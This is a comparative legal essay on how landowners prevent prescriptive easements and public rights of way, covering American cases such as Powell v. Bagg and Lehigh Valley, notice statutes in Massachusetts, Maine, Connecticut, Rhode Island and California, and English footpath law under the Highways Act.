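American judges were already arguing about this question before *Dalton*. The leading case for the view that protest is enough to stop the right is *Powell v. Bagg*, decided by the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court in 1857. The defendant's aqueduct ran across Powell's land to the defendant's own premises, and he claimed that more than 20 years of use gave him the right to enter and dig up the soil to repair it. Powell wanted to show that he had met the defendant and his servants on the land, forbidden them to enter and ordered them off.

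The trial judge did not make clear to the jury that this could defeat the claim. On appeal, Judge Bigelow said the owner did not have to commit "an assault and battery" to protect his rights. An easement by long use depends on the owner's acquiescence, and an owner has not acquiesced if he stands on his land and forbids the use before the 20 years are up. Bigelow required the owner to act in good faith, as someone asserting his own title.

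He also distinguished easements from adverse possession, a distinction later courts disputed. In adverse possession the occupier has put the owner out, and the owner does not regain possession merely by forbidding the occupation. In an easement case the owner remains in possession throughout, so the claimant depends on the owner's acquiescence.

In Illinois, *Chicago & Northwestern Railway Co. v. Hoag* (1878) took this further. Water from the railway's tank had spread over Hoag's lot and frozen several feet deep. The company claimed a right to let the water flow there, but the owner had complained verbally. The court held that it did not matter whether the owner had complained on the land or elsewhere.

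The leading case on the other side is *Lehigh Valley Railroad*, decided in 1881. McFarlan owned a mill on the Rockaway River in New Jersey, upstream of a canal company's dam. The company had raised the dam over the years, causing water to back up and interfere with his mill. The railroad, which leased the canal, argued that the company had gained a right to the higher dam through long use. The trial judge told the jury that spoken protests would prevent the company from gaining that right, even if nobody had obstructed the use.

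The Supreme Court of New Jersey reversed the judgment. Judge Depue held that only a "suable act" could stop long use from becoming a right, meaning an obstruction that the claimant could sue over if he had the right. If Mrs Hale locks the gate, Mr Price can ask a court to decide whether he may cross, but if she only tells him to stop, he has nothing to sue over, and the dispute may remain unsettled until the witnesses are dead. Depue imagined someone who had used an easement for 30 years and then lost it because an opponent swore that protests had been made at "some remote but serviceable time".

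His worry about evidence is a good one, because spoken words leave no record and a landowner facing a claim has good reason to exaggerate them. His argument about lawsuits is less convincing when the protest comes early. If Mrs Hale forbids Mr Price to cross in 2012, he has only 12 years of use. If she then locked the gate and he sued, he would lose, and the lawsuit would only confirm what she had already told him.

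Depue added that protests strengthen a claim, because a person who continues in defiance of them plainly believes he has a right. This argument conflates adverse use with the owner's acquiescence. In American law, a claimant's use must be adverse, which means roughly that it does not depend on the owner's permission. Defying the owner's protests is good evidence of that. But if the owner must also have acquiesced, her protests are evidence that she did not. The argument therefore works only if acquiescence means no more than failing to obstruct the use.

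Depue tried to explain *Powell* as a case about the threat of force. On his reading, a man ordered off the land might leave because he expected the owner to throw him off, and he could sue over that. Depue saw no other reason for the Massachusetts court to limit its rule to words spoken on the land. The court later gave him some support in *Brayden v. New York, New Haven, & Hartford Railroad* (1898). It said that an owner need not "battle successfully for his rights" as long as he asserts them by an overt act, but 41 years after *Powell* it still called the effect of verbal protest alone a "disputed point" and left it open.

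A rule that requires obstruction is especially hard on owners who cannot close their land. The Supreme Court of New Jersey (1915) considered a railroad that had to keep a road open so that people could reach its freight station. Under *Lehigh Valley*, the company could not protect itself by objecting, and it could not block the road without cutting off its own customers. The judges acknowledged the argument that the railroad "could have done nothing" to prevent the public from gaining a right.

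Maine's Supreme Judicial Court took the opposite course in *Dartnell v. Bidwell* (1916). An old deed gave Grace Bidwell the right to use a cart road across Ellen Dartnell's land, but she claimed a further stretch by long use. While the period was still running, Dartnell wrote to her, forbidding her to use the new stretch and telling her to go back to the cart road. The trial judge refused to tell the jury that the letter had stopped the period, and he told them that the owner's acquiescence was not necessary.

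Chief Justice Savage held that he was wrong on both points. Acquiescence is "consent by silence", so an owner who objects has not acquiesced. Savage thought that the court in *Lehigh Valley* had taken its rule from adverse possession, where the owner has to enter the land or sue, without noticing that easements have a different legal basis. Later Maine judges applied the rule to spoken objections. In *Noyes v. Levine* (1931), where one party claimed a right to pile and saw wood on the other's land, they said that verbal protest alone could show a lack of acquiescence. Another Maine court, citing *Dartnell v. Bidwell*, said that one demonstration of non-acquiescence was enough, which is much less than the continuous protests Bowen had in mind.

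By then American courts were sharply divided over protest. Tiffany, in *Sec 528 Protests and interference by landowner*, part of a treatise on property law, listed decisions in favour of protest from Illinois, Maine, Massachusetts, Pennsylvania, Virginia and West Virginia. Those against included decisions from California, Connecticut and New Jersey. He thought the weight of authority was "perhaps" against it, and his list supports no firmer conclusion.

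The American Law Institute, a body of judges, academics and practitioners that publishes influential summaries of the law called Restatements, sided with New Jersey in 1944. Its rule, quoted by a dissenting judge in the road dispute *Garrett v. Mueller*, was that an owner could interrupt a use only by pursuing a lawsuit to judgment or by making the use stop, at least for a time. If Mrs Hale locks the gate but Mr Price climbs over it every morning, she has not interrupted his use. Here the rule is harsher on owners than *Brayden*, where the owner did not have to succeed in stopping the use. The Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Property: Servitudes*, published in 2000, also requires the use to continue without effective interruption.

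The American Law Institute's reporters are now preparing a fourth Restatement of Property. *Restating the Law of Prescriptive Easements* urges them to adopt the rule most American courts already follow: an unexplained use is presumed adverse, except in certain special circumstances where permission is presumed. When a court presumes that the use was adverse, an owner who stayed silent starts at a disadvantage, so it matters more whether a letter of protest would have been enough to stop the right from arising.

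### When use looks like possession

Both *Powell* and *Dartnell* depend on a clear line between using land and possessing it. In *Unifying Adverse Possession and Prescription*, Inaraja Vera (2026) argues that no such line exists, because rights over land vary by degrees in how much they let the holder do and how far they keep others out. A right to walk across a yard hardly affects the owner, but a right to use part of it as a driveway and garden may leave her with almost nothing. American courts have sometimes treated easements of that kind like possession and required the claimant to prove everything needed for ownership.

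Differences between the uses may explain some of the disagreement over protest. The aqueduct owner in *Powell* came onto the land to make repairs, and Bidwell used a road. In *Lehigh Valley*, the dam constantly held water against another man's property, and Depue said that flooding land was really, though not technically, a partial dispossession. A court that sees a use as a kind of occupation will naturally expect the owner to do more than complain.

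Inaraja Vera describes a dispute in Colorado that began in 2021, when Taralyn Romero bought land beside a creek and a public park. Jefferson County and the public had used part of the land for decades to reach the creek. When Romero put up a fence, the county sued, claiming that it owned the disputed land under its deed or by adverse possession, or at least had an easement over it for public recreation. The two sides settled in 2023, and the county paid Romero $250,000 in return for a deed giving up her claim to part of the land.

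If Maine's rules had applied and an earlier owner had written to the county in its tenth year of use, telling it to keep off, the letter would have stopped the county from gaining an easement to cross the land, but not from gaining ownership of the land itself. Supporters of the distinction can reply that an owner who has lost possession has a clearer reason to sue than one whose neighbour walks across the land twice a day. That is fair where somebody has built a house on the land, but the case is much less clear where a county maintains a creek bank and lets people swim there.

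Even in Maine, an owner who relies on a letter must be able to prove many years later that she sent it and that the other side received it. A state statute already provided for a written notice that the owner served on the claimant and recorded in a public register. Savage held that Dartnell did not have to use this procedure, because a letter was enough if Dartnell could prove that it had reached Bidwell. Recording the notice preserved the evidence and gave later buyers of Bidwell's land notice that the owner next door had objected.

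## American statutes: posted and recorded notices from Massachusetts to California

Ellen Dartnell had a safer option than a letter. The Maine Legislature's *Revised Statutes of the State of Maine* of 1857 let a landowner notify anyone claiming a right of way, in writing, that he intended to contest it. The landowner, his agent or an officer had to hand the claimant a certified copy or leave it at the claimant's house, and the landowner had three months to record the notice in the registry of deeds. The notice then counted as an interruption, even though nobody had blocked the path. A marginal note cites the previous revision of the state's laws, so Maine owners had this option by 1840, before the judges in *Powell v. Bagg* and *Lehigh Valley* began to argue about protest.

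Massachusetts, Connecticut and Rhode Island have similar statutes. They require the owner to produce a document and let the claimant sue over the notice, which meets both of Judge Depue's objections to spoken protests.

### Six days on a gatepost

The Massachusetts General Court's *Notice of intention to prevent acquisition by custom* (General Laws, chapter 187, section 3, as in force in July 2026) allows an owner who fears that someone may gain an easement over her land to post a notice that she intends to prevent it. The notice must stay in a conspicuous place on the land for six successive days. Use "for any length of time thereafter" cannot create the easement.

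Suppose Mrs Hale lives in Springfield, Massachusetts, and pins such a notice to her gatepost from 1 to 6 June 2012. Mr Price has been crossing her land for 12 of the 20 years he needs to gain a right. He can go on crossing until 2040 without gaining one, and she never has to put the notice up again. In England, by contrast, he could begin a new period as soon as she took the notice down.

Section 3 does not require Mr Price to have read the notice, so it binds him even if he was away that week. It also binds people who move in long afterwards. An owner who wants a particular neighbour to know can instead have a copy served on him as an officer would serve a summons, but this protects her only against the people she serves.

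Mrs Hale's notice tells Mr Price only that his walking through her yard will not become a legal right. It neither forbids him to cross nor gives him permission, so he can keep walking through every morning. This suits an owner who doesn't mind the use, but it is hard on a neighbour who misses the notice and then builds a garage that he can reach only across the owner's yard.

An officer qualified to serve court papers who posts or serves the notice can also certify this on the original. If the certificate and notice are recorded at the registry of deeds within three months, they are conclusive evidence of the posting or service. Section 3 does not require recording for the notice to take effect, but an owner who skips it may have to prove decades later that the notice was posted for six days.

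Under section 4, reproduced in Justia's *Effect of notice* (2017), the notice counts as "a disturbance of the easement". Mr Price can therefore sue at once, without waiting for a locked gate, to find out whether he already has a right. If he wins, he recovers his full costs, even if the court awards him only token damages.

This fits the test that the Massachusetts judges used in *Brayden v. New York*, the 1898 railroad case. The company had closed an opening in its fence, and somebody soon tore the obstruction down. The judges held that the company had done enough, because anyone with a right of way could have sued over the obstruction. Under section 4, a claimant can sue over a posted notice in the same way.

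Section 3 is about preventing someone from acquiring an easement, so the six-day notice does not help an owner whose neighbour has already completed 20 years of use. A footnote to *Prescriptive Easement* (2022), a model instruction for Massachusetts juries, misleadingly lists posting among the ways to "terminate the easement".

Massachusetts judges had also declined to require owners to close a way every year, the practice at Lincoln's Inn. *Durgin v. Lowell* (1862; *85 Mass. 398* on Midpage) concerned a way that had opened between 1836 and 1839. The court rejected the suggestion that the company should have fenced off the entrance once a year to stop the public from gaining a right, calling this "a burdensome formality" that would have obstructed the company's own use. It presumed from the circumstances that the public had been there by permission. It also mentioned an 1846 act to prevent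 the dedication of highways, which came too late to apply to this way.

### Maine, Connecticut and Rhode Island

In Maine, an owner originally had to notify the claimant in person or at his property. The Maine Legislature's *Limitation of Real Actions* (1916) still provided for written notice of this kind. Legislators later added the six-day posting. In 1971, the Maine Legislature's *House Amendment "B" to H. P. 708, L. D. 954* let owners in the state's "unorganized territory", the large and mostly forested areas with no local government, record a notice at the registry of deeds instead of posting it. The change was sensible, since people using the land might never see a notice posted for six days in the northern woods.

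The Maine Legislature's current text, *Acquisition of rights-of-way and easements by adverse possession; notice to prevent*, keeps all three methods. An owner can post a notice, record one if the land is in unorganized territory, or have an officer serve one on a particular person. The section sets no expiry date for a posted or recorded notice.

Maine's *Dedication of land in the unorganized territory to public use* (Justia, 2010) lets an owner there record a notice that he does not intend to dedicate his land. If he records nothing, nobody may infer that he does intend to. Without that rule, the lack of a notice could have been used against owners who had not heard of the new procedure.

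People who already have an easement must sometimes object too. Suppose Mr Price has gained his right in Maine and Mrs Hale then builds a wall across the path. If the wall stays for 20 uninterrupted years, he can lose the right. Under Justia's *Adverse obstruction on rights-of-way; interruption by notice* (2010), he can prevent this by having a written notice served on her and recorded.

In Connecticut, use can become a legal right after 15 years. The state's statutes require the owner to serve a notice like a summons on the person claiming or using the way and to record it within three months. Posting a notice on the owner's own land is not enough. If the claimant or user and his agent are out of the state, the owner serves the tenant or occupant of that person's property or, if there is none, posts the notice on his house or another conspicuous part of the property. This puts the notice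 where he is most likely to hear of it, as did Justinian's rule that owners publish their protest where the possessor lived.

Connecticut owners have lost cases because they relied on ordinary signs. In Quimbee's *Frech v. Piontkowski*, neighbouring families had boated, fished and swum in a reservoir. Piontkowski occasionally tried to stop them and posted "no trespassing" signs, but he never gave the statutory notice. In 2010 the Connecticut Supreme Court held that his efforts had not interrupted the families' use, and they kept an easement for recreation. In an earlier Connecticut case, 28 years of use despite a "no trespassing" sign had established a right of way.

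An English court would probably have treated Piontkowski's signs, if clear enough, as an objection that made the use contentious. A Connecticut owner who puts up an ordinary sign may believe she has protected her land when she has only produced evidence that the neighbours ignored her. Serving and recording the formal notice takes more work, but she can then let the neighbours swim for another 50 years without their gaining a right to do so.

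In *Zavisza v. Hastings* (1955), the owners gave statutory notice on 10 May 1952 to a man who was using a road across their property. The trial court found that he and the people before him had used it for about a hundred years, so the notice came roughly 85 years too late to stop the use from becoming a legal right.

In *Finkelstein v. 45 Lake Drive, LLC* (2025), a Connecticut appeal court upheld a judgment against a man who claimed a right to cross a neighbour's land. His use was not open and visible, because he had not maintained the area where he crossed, had left no physical trace, and the previous owner had not known about it. An owner in that position does not need to post or record a notice, since the law does not require her to dispute a use she could not have discovered.

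Rhode Island has the broadest of the four notices. The Rhode Island Legislature's *Notice of intent to dispute interrupting adverse possession* lets an owner use the notice against someone who may gain ownership of the land or an easement over it. Any disinterested person may serve the notice, provided he makes a sworn statement that he has done so. The statute dates back to at least 1896. Under the Legislature's *Action by claimant in possession after notice of intent to dispute*, the person who receives the notice can sue to have his right decided and recover full costs if he wins.

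| State | How the owner gives notice | Must the owner record it? | Does the same notice stop claims to ownership? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts | Posts it on her land for six days, or serves a named person | No, but a recorded certificate is conclusive proof | No |
| Maine | Posts it for six days, serves a named person, or records it if the land is in unorganized territory | Only if she chooses recording in place of posting; a recorded certificate is conclusive proof | No |
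| Connecticut | Serves the person claiming or using the way | Yes, within three months | No, but a separate provision of 1996 allows a similar notice |
| Rhode Island | Serves the person claiming or using the land | Yes, within three months | Yes |

### California's recorded permission

Under California's statute, the owner announces that she permits a use rather than that she will contest it. She can do this even if no one has asked for permission.

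Section 813 of the California Civil Code lets a landowner record a description of her land with a notice that any use of it by the public or any person is "by permission, and subject to control, of owner" (Justia, *California Civil Code Section 801-813*, 2010). She can record it in any county that contains part of the land. While the notice remains in effect, it is conclusive evidence that later use was permissive, so Mr Price could not rebut it even with ten witnesses who swore that he had never had or wanted her permission.

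If people other than the general public use the land, the owner must also send them the notice by registered mail, or it has no effect against them. Suppose Mrs Hale, who lives in Sacramento, records a notice in January 2003 but forgets to send Mr Price a copy. His five years continue to run, and he can still gain his right in January 2005. The notice does protect her against hikers, although they are much less likely than Mr Price to see it.

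The owner can revoke the notice by recording a revocation in the same office. Until then, she may not prevent any appropriate public use "by physical obstruction, notice or otherwise". This stops her from claiming in court that she allowed public use while she was keeping people out. She can set reasonable restrictions on when, where and how people use the land. If she closes a trail at dusk, for example, walking it at midnight would not count towards a claim that she had dedicated it.

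The penalty for breaking the no-blocking rule is uncertain. A lawyer writing in DPF Law's *Vineyard Property* found no appeal decision on it, but expected courts to hold that an owner who obstructs a permitted use loses the protection of the notice. At least one trial court the lawyer had seen refused to do so. It is safer to record the revocation first and then lock the gate. New use can count again once the notice is revoked, so the owner should not wait long before locking the gate.

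Some owners dislike section 813 because they have to write to a neighbour whose use of the road they resent and tell him that he may continue. Telling him in person is not a reliable substitute because, according to DPF Law, permission he has never accepted doesn't protect the owner unless she uses section 813 or the sign in section 1008. The firm advises getting him to sign a short letter acknowledging that he has permission, but the letter binds only him, and other people may be using the road too.

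### The permission sign

Section 1008 of California's Civil Code provides that no use of land, "no matter how long continued", can become an easement by prescription if the owner puts up signs reading "Right to pass by permission, and subject to control, of owner", followed by a reference to the section, or something close to that wording. The section dates from 1965. Justia's *California Civil Code Section 1008* (2024) lists no later amendment, and Counsel Stack's *California § 1008* (2026) still gives the original text.

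The owner can post a sign at each entrance, or post signs along the boundary no more than 200 feet apart. She doesn't have to write to anyone or record anything. The sign mentions only a right to pass, but section 1008 applies to any use, so a neighbour who parks on the land should not be able to gain a parking easement while the signs are up.

The choice of method matters little to Mrs Hale, who has one gate and needs one sign, but it matters much more on a ranch. A square parcel of 40 acres is 1,320 feet on each side, so its perimeter is 5,280 feet, or one mile. To keep every gap between signs to 200 feet or less, the owner needs 27 signs, spaced about 196 feet apart. If he wants one on every corner, he needs 28, because each side then has to have seven gaps.

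The number of signs also depends on the shape of the land. A 40-acre strip a mile long and 330 feet wide has a perimeter of 11,220 feet and would need 57 signs. If the owner has fenced the land and left two gates, he needs only two signs, whatever its shape. But section 1008 does not define an entrance, and on unfenced land a neighbour could argue that any gap in the trees was one. The owner can avoid that argument by posting signs along the boundary instead.

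Signs also disappear, especially when neighbours are already quarrelling. Section 1008 has no rule for an inland owner whose sign somebody has torn down. DPF Law recommends keeping a log with dated photographs from the day the signs go up, and inspecting the signs regularly, such as every month or every six months. An owner who photographs 27 signs every six months will take about 270 photographs in five years.

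A sign can stop long use from becoming a legal right if it is posted early enough. In *Grant v. Ratliff* (Justia), the Grants bought parcel A in 1997, and Ratliff then posted section 1008 signs on neighbouring parcel B. The trial court found that the only possible period of continuous adverse use had begun in 1994, when a tenant leased parcel A. The Grants therefore had three years at most, and they needed five.

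### A sign from the wrong person

In *Aaron v. Dunham*, decided by a California appeal court in 2006, a permission sign failed because the wrong person had put it up. According to the law firm Kronick Moskovitz Tiedemann & Girard (KMTG), Texaco had leased land in Fortuna to extract natural gas and had built a road to its wells. The road crossed the Dunhams' property, and the owners of the property next door used it as a convenient way home for more than 20 years, without interruption from at least 1990 to 1995.

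Shortly before the Aarons bought that neighbouring property in 2000, the Dunhams told the sellers they were revoking permission to use the road. The Aarons moved in and sued. According to Inman's *Homeowners sue after neighbors block access road* (2007), the Aarons could not claim a right of way by necessity because they had another, less convenient route to the public road. They had to rely on the years of use by earlier owners.

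The Dunhams relied on a sign that made use of the road subject to permission. But section 1008 applies only if "the owner of such property" posts the sign, and Texaco, a tenant, had posted this one. The court held that Texaco had no legal authority to grant permission. Bernhardt (2006), in *Posting property and prescriptive easements*, summarises the point more narrowly, saying that the tenant was not the landowner's authorised agent. The law firm Bullivant likewise advises that an authorised agent can put up a valid sign. The Aarons kept their easement, which had existed for about five years before the Dunhams tried to revoke permission.

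The result is harsh if signs are meant to inform passers-by, since a driver on the Texaco road would have learned the same thing whoever posted the sign, and probably wouldn't have known who did. It makes more sense if the purpose is to make owners act. The Dunhams had done nothing themselves, and Texaco, which needed the road only for its gas wells, had no reason to protect their title. In Massachusetts and Maine, an owner's agent, guardian or conservator can give the statutory notice, but notice from a tenant acting for himself would presumably fail there too. An owner who leases out her land could avoid the problem with a sentence in the lease authorising the tenant to post signs on her behalf.

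### Beaches, and the general bar on public claims

The neighbours in *Aaron* claimed a private easement, but a separate line of Californian cases concerned claims by the public. In 1970 the California Supreme Court decided two of them together, *Gion v. City of Santa Cruz* and *Dietz v. King*, in a ruling lawyers usually call *Gion-Dietz*. People had used private coastal land for recreation for years, and in *Dietz* they had reached it by a dirt road. The court held that the owners had impliedly dedicated rights in the land to the public.

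The same court later summarised the ruling in *Scher v. Burke* (2017, FindLaw). Claimants had to show only that people had used the land "as they would have used public land" for more than five years. Courts would not presume that the owner had allowed this use, so he had to prove that he had given the public permission or genuinely tried to keep people out. The city had also helped to maintain the land in *Gion*, but the court did not treat that as essential.

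Critics complained that the ruling punished generous owners. A man who had let families picnic on his beach lost control of it, while a neighbour who had fenced his beach kept it. The ruling also gave every other owner on the coast a reason to build a fence quickly. The church's lawyer made much the same argument to the House of Lords in *Sunningwell* almost 30 years later, and lost. The California legislature accepted it the year after the ruling.

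California legislators enacted section 1009 in 1971, and it took effect on 4 March 1972, according to the lawyer Glen Hansen. They wrote in it that they wanted owners to keep land open for recreation, and that the threat of losing rights was forcing owners to shut people out. Under the general rule, in Justia's *California Civil Code Section 1006-1009* (2010), no public use after the section took effect can give the public a permanent right unless the owner makes an express, written and irrevocable offer of the land and a public body accepts it. The rule applies whether or not the owner has recorded a section 813 notice or put up section 1008 signs.

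An inland owner can therefore let the public walk across his land indefinitely without doing anything to protect himself. A claimant can still rely on use before March 1972, but the required five years must have begun by March 1967. Proving this today requires old photographs or witnesses who remember the use.

Land that a public body looks after is an exception. If a county spends public money on visible improvements, or on cleaning or maintaining the land for public use, and the owner knows or should know about it, the county can gain a permanent right after five years. The owner, who can more easily notice county work than a few people walking dogs, can prevent this by expressly permitting the use or taking reasonable steps to stop it.

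### The coast

The general bar does not protect owners on the coast. For this purpose, coastal land extends 1,000 yards inland from the mean high tide line, or to the nearest public road if that is closer. A house just across the coast road therefore counts as inland. Owners on the seaward side remain exposed to *Gion-Dietz* unless they take one of these steps:

- put up section 1008 signs, and replace any that disappear at least once a year;
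- publish a statement of permission in a local newspaper every year;
- record a section 813 notice;
- sign a written agreement with a federal, state or local agency that provides for public use.

While one of these steps is in effect, a court cannot consider evidence of later public use as proof of implied dedication. The owner may restrict the time, place and manner of the use she has permitted, but may not block it.

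The newspaper option is close to the yearly proclamation that Valentinian and Valens thought too much to ask of Roman landlords. A California owner can avoid it by recording a section 813 notice, which she doesn't have to renew. There seems to be little reason to choose the newspaper, except perhaps to be able to let the permission lapse without going to the recorder's office.

All four steps involve giving permission, so none suits an owner who wants the beach to herself. She has to rely on the other defence in *Gion-Dietz*, a genuine attempt to keep the public out. Legislators wanted to remove the incentive to fence, but on the coast they only gave owners who welcome the public an equally safe alternative.

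### *Scher v. Burke*

For decades, lawyers disagreed about whether section 1009 covered every public use or only recreation. Jaime Scher and Jane McAllister owned land in Topanga Canyon, Los Angeles County, and wanted to reach it on two roads across their neighbours' property, but some of the neighbours had put up gates. Scher and McAllister argued that earlier owners had dedicated the roads to the public, partly because the public had driven on them for more than five years.

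The trial judge agreed, holding that section 1009 did not restrict the dedication of roads for purposes other than recreation. A 2004 appeal decision, *Hanshaw v. Long Valley Road Association*, supported that view. The Court of Appeal reversed, and the state's Supreme Court unanimously upheld the reversal in June 2017.

Justice Kruger based her opinion mainly on the words "no use". Scher and McAllister pointed out that the legislators had mentioned recreation when they explained their aims, but Kruger replied that they had left the word out of the rule itself. She also suggested that a broad rule made practical sense, because under a narrower one, an owner who could not tell recreational visitors from other people might shut everyone out to be safe. That seems right, since an owner who sees a car go by cannot know whether the driver is going to a picnic or going home.

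The plaintiffs had a better argument about sections 813 and 1008, that inland owners would not need recorded notices or signs if the public could never gain rights by using inland property. Kruger answered that coastal owners still need them, and that they may show an owner's express permission where a public body maintains the land. Most importantly, Kruger said, they also stop private claims, which section 1009 does not affect.

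If a thousand strangers use Mrs Hale's inland yard as a short cut, they gain no right to it, but her neighbour, Mr Price, can gain an easement by crossing it every day for five years, unless she has objected, put up a sign or sent him a section 813 notice. The distinction has some logic, since she can identify Mr Price and deal with him but cannot write to a thousand strangers. However, an owner who has heard that California abolished this sort of claim in 1972 may still lose to a neighbour.

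In August 2017, the Supreme Court of California modified its opinion in *Scher v. Burke* to correct a sentence about the judgment, and refused a rehearing. The ruling also affected a dispute over a pedestrian path, *Mikkelsen v. Hansen* (2019), in which residents had won an injunction against a wall across the path. The Supreme Court decided *Scher* while that case was on appeal, and both sides accepted that it superseded at least part of the judgment in the residents' favour.

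### Land that needs no protection

Public bodies in California do not have to put up signs, record notices or watch their boundaries. Under section 1007 of the Civil Code, no possession of land belonging to the state or any public entity can become a right against the owner, "no matter how long continued". The same applies to property that a public utility has dedicated to public use. The immunity covers ownership, easements and water rights.

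Section 1007 can be defended on the grounds that a parks department may own far more land than its staff can inspect, and that the public should not lose a meadow because officials failed to notice a fence. But many private owners cannot inspect their land either, and the section protects a small city with one park as fully as it protects the state. Combined with section 1009, it also produces a lopsided result. A California county that maintains a private creek bank can gain a permanent right in five years, but the bank's owner could mow the county's land for 50 years without gaining any right.

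### When the neighbour claims the land itself

The section 1008 sign prevents only an "easement by prescription". If Mr Price fences off a strip of Mrs Hale's yard to grow vegetables, he is claiming the strip itself, and her sign does not settle that claim. Section 813 is less clear. A recorded notice applies to "any use whatsoever" and to disputes over a "prescriptive right", and section 1007 uses the phrase "a title by prescription" for ownership gained by long possession, so she could argue that a notice she had mailed to him covered the strip. Relying on that argument would be risky, because a man who has fenced her out is hardly using the land subject to her control.

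In Massachusetts, Chief Justice Qua (1952) dealt with the equivalent question in *Rothery v. MacDonald*, a dispute over a strip of beach at Scituate Harbor about 300 feet long and 25 feet wide. The Rotherys and earlier owners had rented out three summer cottages there since 1924. MacDonald also claimed the strip. In about 1938 he moved a shack onto it, where he stored moss and sometimes camped, and in 1940 he posted a notice under section 3.

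That was only 16 years into the 20-year period, so an effective notice would have been in time. But Qua held that section 3 concerned only easements and that the notice had not interrupted the Rotherys' possession. It might have been up for only six days, on a tiny part of the land, while the tenants continued their holidays. The trial judge had thought the notice helped the Rotherys, because staying on despite it made their possession "all the more open and defiant". The shack, however, had interrupted their possession of the ground it stood on and half the distance to the cottages on either side, so MacDonald kept that land.

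A Rhode Island owner in MacDonald's position could have served and recorded a notice against claims of ownership too. According to the Rhode Island Judiciary, a woman named Dupee recorded such a notice against her neighbours in 1992. She had kept sheep, goats and pigs on part of the disputed strip. In 1996 Connecticut's legislators allowed owners to serve and record a notice against claims of adverse possession, according to a Connecticut General Assembly research report (2006). California's statutes provide no sign that owners can post against such claims, so Mrs Hale would have to get the fence moved.

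## English public paths since 1932: notices, deposited maps and declarations

An inland owner in California can let the public walk across her land indefinitely without losing any rights over it. But in England, if the public walks a path for 20 years and the owner does nothing to oppose it, the law presumes that she has given it to them as a highway, which can be a footpath or bridleway as well as a road. She can prevent this by putting a sign on the path or by sending the council a map and some forms.

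### Why Parliament replaced the old fiction

Before 1932, long use was only evidence that an owner had dedicated a path, and a court could reject that evidence. In the 2007 House of Lords case *Godmanchester*, Lord Scott gave the example of a roadway in Folkestone that people had walked along without interruption since about 1827. Local householders did not want to pay for street works there, so they argued that the roadway was already a public highway and that everyone should share the cost. The justices decided that no owner had dedicated it, and in 1914 the Lords held that they were entitled to reach that decision.

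In a 1938 case, Lord Justice Scott compared English law unfavourably with Scottish law, under which 40 years of use as of right was enough to prove a public path. An English court also had to ask who had owned the land, whether that person had the power to dedicate a path to the public, and sometimes when he had done so, although the dedication was "usually quite imaginary". A later judge called proof of dedication an "Alice in Wonderland requirement". Claimants with plenty of evidence of use often lost.

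The Rights of Way Act 1932 kept the requirement that the owner dedicate a way to the public, but made the owner disprove the dedication. The rule is now in section 31 of the Highways Act 1980. If the public has used a way as of right and without interruption for 20 years, the law treats the owner as having dedicated it, unless there is "sufficient evidence" that the owner did not intend to do so during those years. Since 2006, driving motor vehicles along a way has not been able to create a public right to drive there.

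Claimants can still use the older common law, under which fewer than 20 years of use may be enough, but they must prove that the owner meant to dedicate the path. They may have to use the common law for paths on Crown land, where section 31 does not normally apply, according to the Planning Inspectorate's withdrawn guidelines for inspectors, *Wildlife and Countryside Act 1981*.

### Counting back from a challenge

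For a public path, the 20 years are counted back from the day when someone brings the public's right to use it "into question", rather than from a lawsuit, as under the Prescription Act 1832. An owner can do this by putting up a notice, locking a gate or turning people back. Other people can do it too, and the Planning Inspectorate described a case in which the person who challenged the public lived in a house that the track served but did not own the track.

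If nobody has challenged the public's use, a walker can apply to have the path added to the definitive map, the council's official record of public rights of way. The 20-year period is then counted back from the date of the application.

Under this method of counting, walkers need not hurry to court, unlike claimants under the 1832 Act. An owner who locks a gate after 25 years of public use cannot defeat their claim by keeping it locked, because the relevant 20 years ended when she locked it. But her first effective challenge also fixes the period for which a court will examine what she did to oppose them.

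### The footpath at Bossington

The leading case on this is the Court of Appeal's *Fairey v Southampton County Council* (1956). A footpath crossed the Bossington estate in Hampshire to a stile near Horsebridge station. Villagers and strangers walked it from 1885 to 1931 without objection from the owners. In 1931 the owner, John Deverell, began telling strangers they had no right to be there, but he did not try to stop his tenants, employees and neighbours. Sir Richard Fairey bought the estate in 1937 and continued this policy. In 1953 the county council included the path in its draft map of public rights of way, and Fairey objected.

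He argued that nobody had brought the public's right into question before 1953, because none of the strangers had disputed what Deverell told them. In his view, the 20 years therefore ran from 1933 to 1953, and the owners had shown throughout that they did not intend to dedicate the path, because they turned strangers away. He lost at quarter sessions, the local court that first heard the case, and in both appeals. The judges held that an owner can bring the right into question even if nobody argues back. Deverell had done so in 1931, so the 20 years ran from 1911 to 1931. The path was public because no owner had objected to anybody using it during that period.

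Lord Justice Denning said that an owner must make the public aware of a challenge to their use of a path, so that they have a reasonable opportunity to respond. Turning back one stranger would not be enough, because a stranger would not know how long people had used the path and would have no reason to defend it. The villagers did know, and they "were the persons to tell". Once told, one of them might tear down the notice, or the council might sue. If nobody did anything, that would tend to show that they had no right of way.

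This test was awkward to apply to Bossington, since Deverell had left the villagers alone. Denning assumed that Deverell had turned strangers away so openly that the villagers realised he was only tolerating their own use of the path. The judges had no information on that point, but Fairey would probably have lost without the assumption. If the villagers knew of no challenge, nothing had brought their right into question before 1953 or shown them in the previous 20 years that the owners did not intend to dedicate the path.

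The result was also hard on Fairey because the Act came into force on 1 January 1934, more than two years after the use that created the path had ended. Mr Justice Stable, who dissented in the first appeal, pointed out that Deverell would have won if the dispute had gone to court in 1931. The Act protected owners who had already won such cases, but not an owner who had never sued because everyone he challenged had left without argument.

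The Court of Appeal nevertheless held that Parliament had intended the Act to cover past use. Denning noted that owners had 17 months between the Act's passing and its start to put up notices. A notice would have stopped a 20-year period that was still running. If the 20 years were already complete, a notice could only help the owner argue that people had used the path because the owner tolerated it, and that argument would get stronger the longer nobody challenged the notice.

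### A sign on the path

Suppose Mrs Hale also owns a field on the edge of town, and people have walked across it by the same route since 1 January 1990. In 2005 she puts up a sign at each end reading "Private land. No public right of way." Under section 31(3), a notice that is visible to people using the path and inconsistent with its being a highway is sufficient evidence that she did not intend to dedicate it, unless someone proves that she did. The walkers have only 15 years of use before the sign, so they have not gained a path.

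If the landowner waits until 2015 to put up the sign, it brings the public's right into question that year, and the court looks at the period from 1995 to 2015. She did nothing during that time, so the path is public.

Section 31(5) covers signs that are torn down or defaced, a problem that California's rules leave to inland owners. If this happens to Mrs Hale's sign, she can write to the council that the path is not dedicated, and her letter has the same effect as the sign. Doing nothing may count against her. The Planning Inspectorate quoted a 1925 judgment on owners who lock a gate, see the public break it down, and put up with it. The judge said that such a failed closure tends to show that the owner has dedicated the path.

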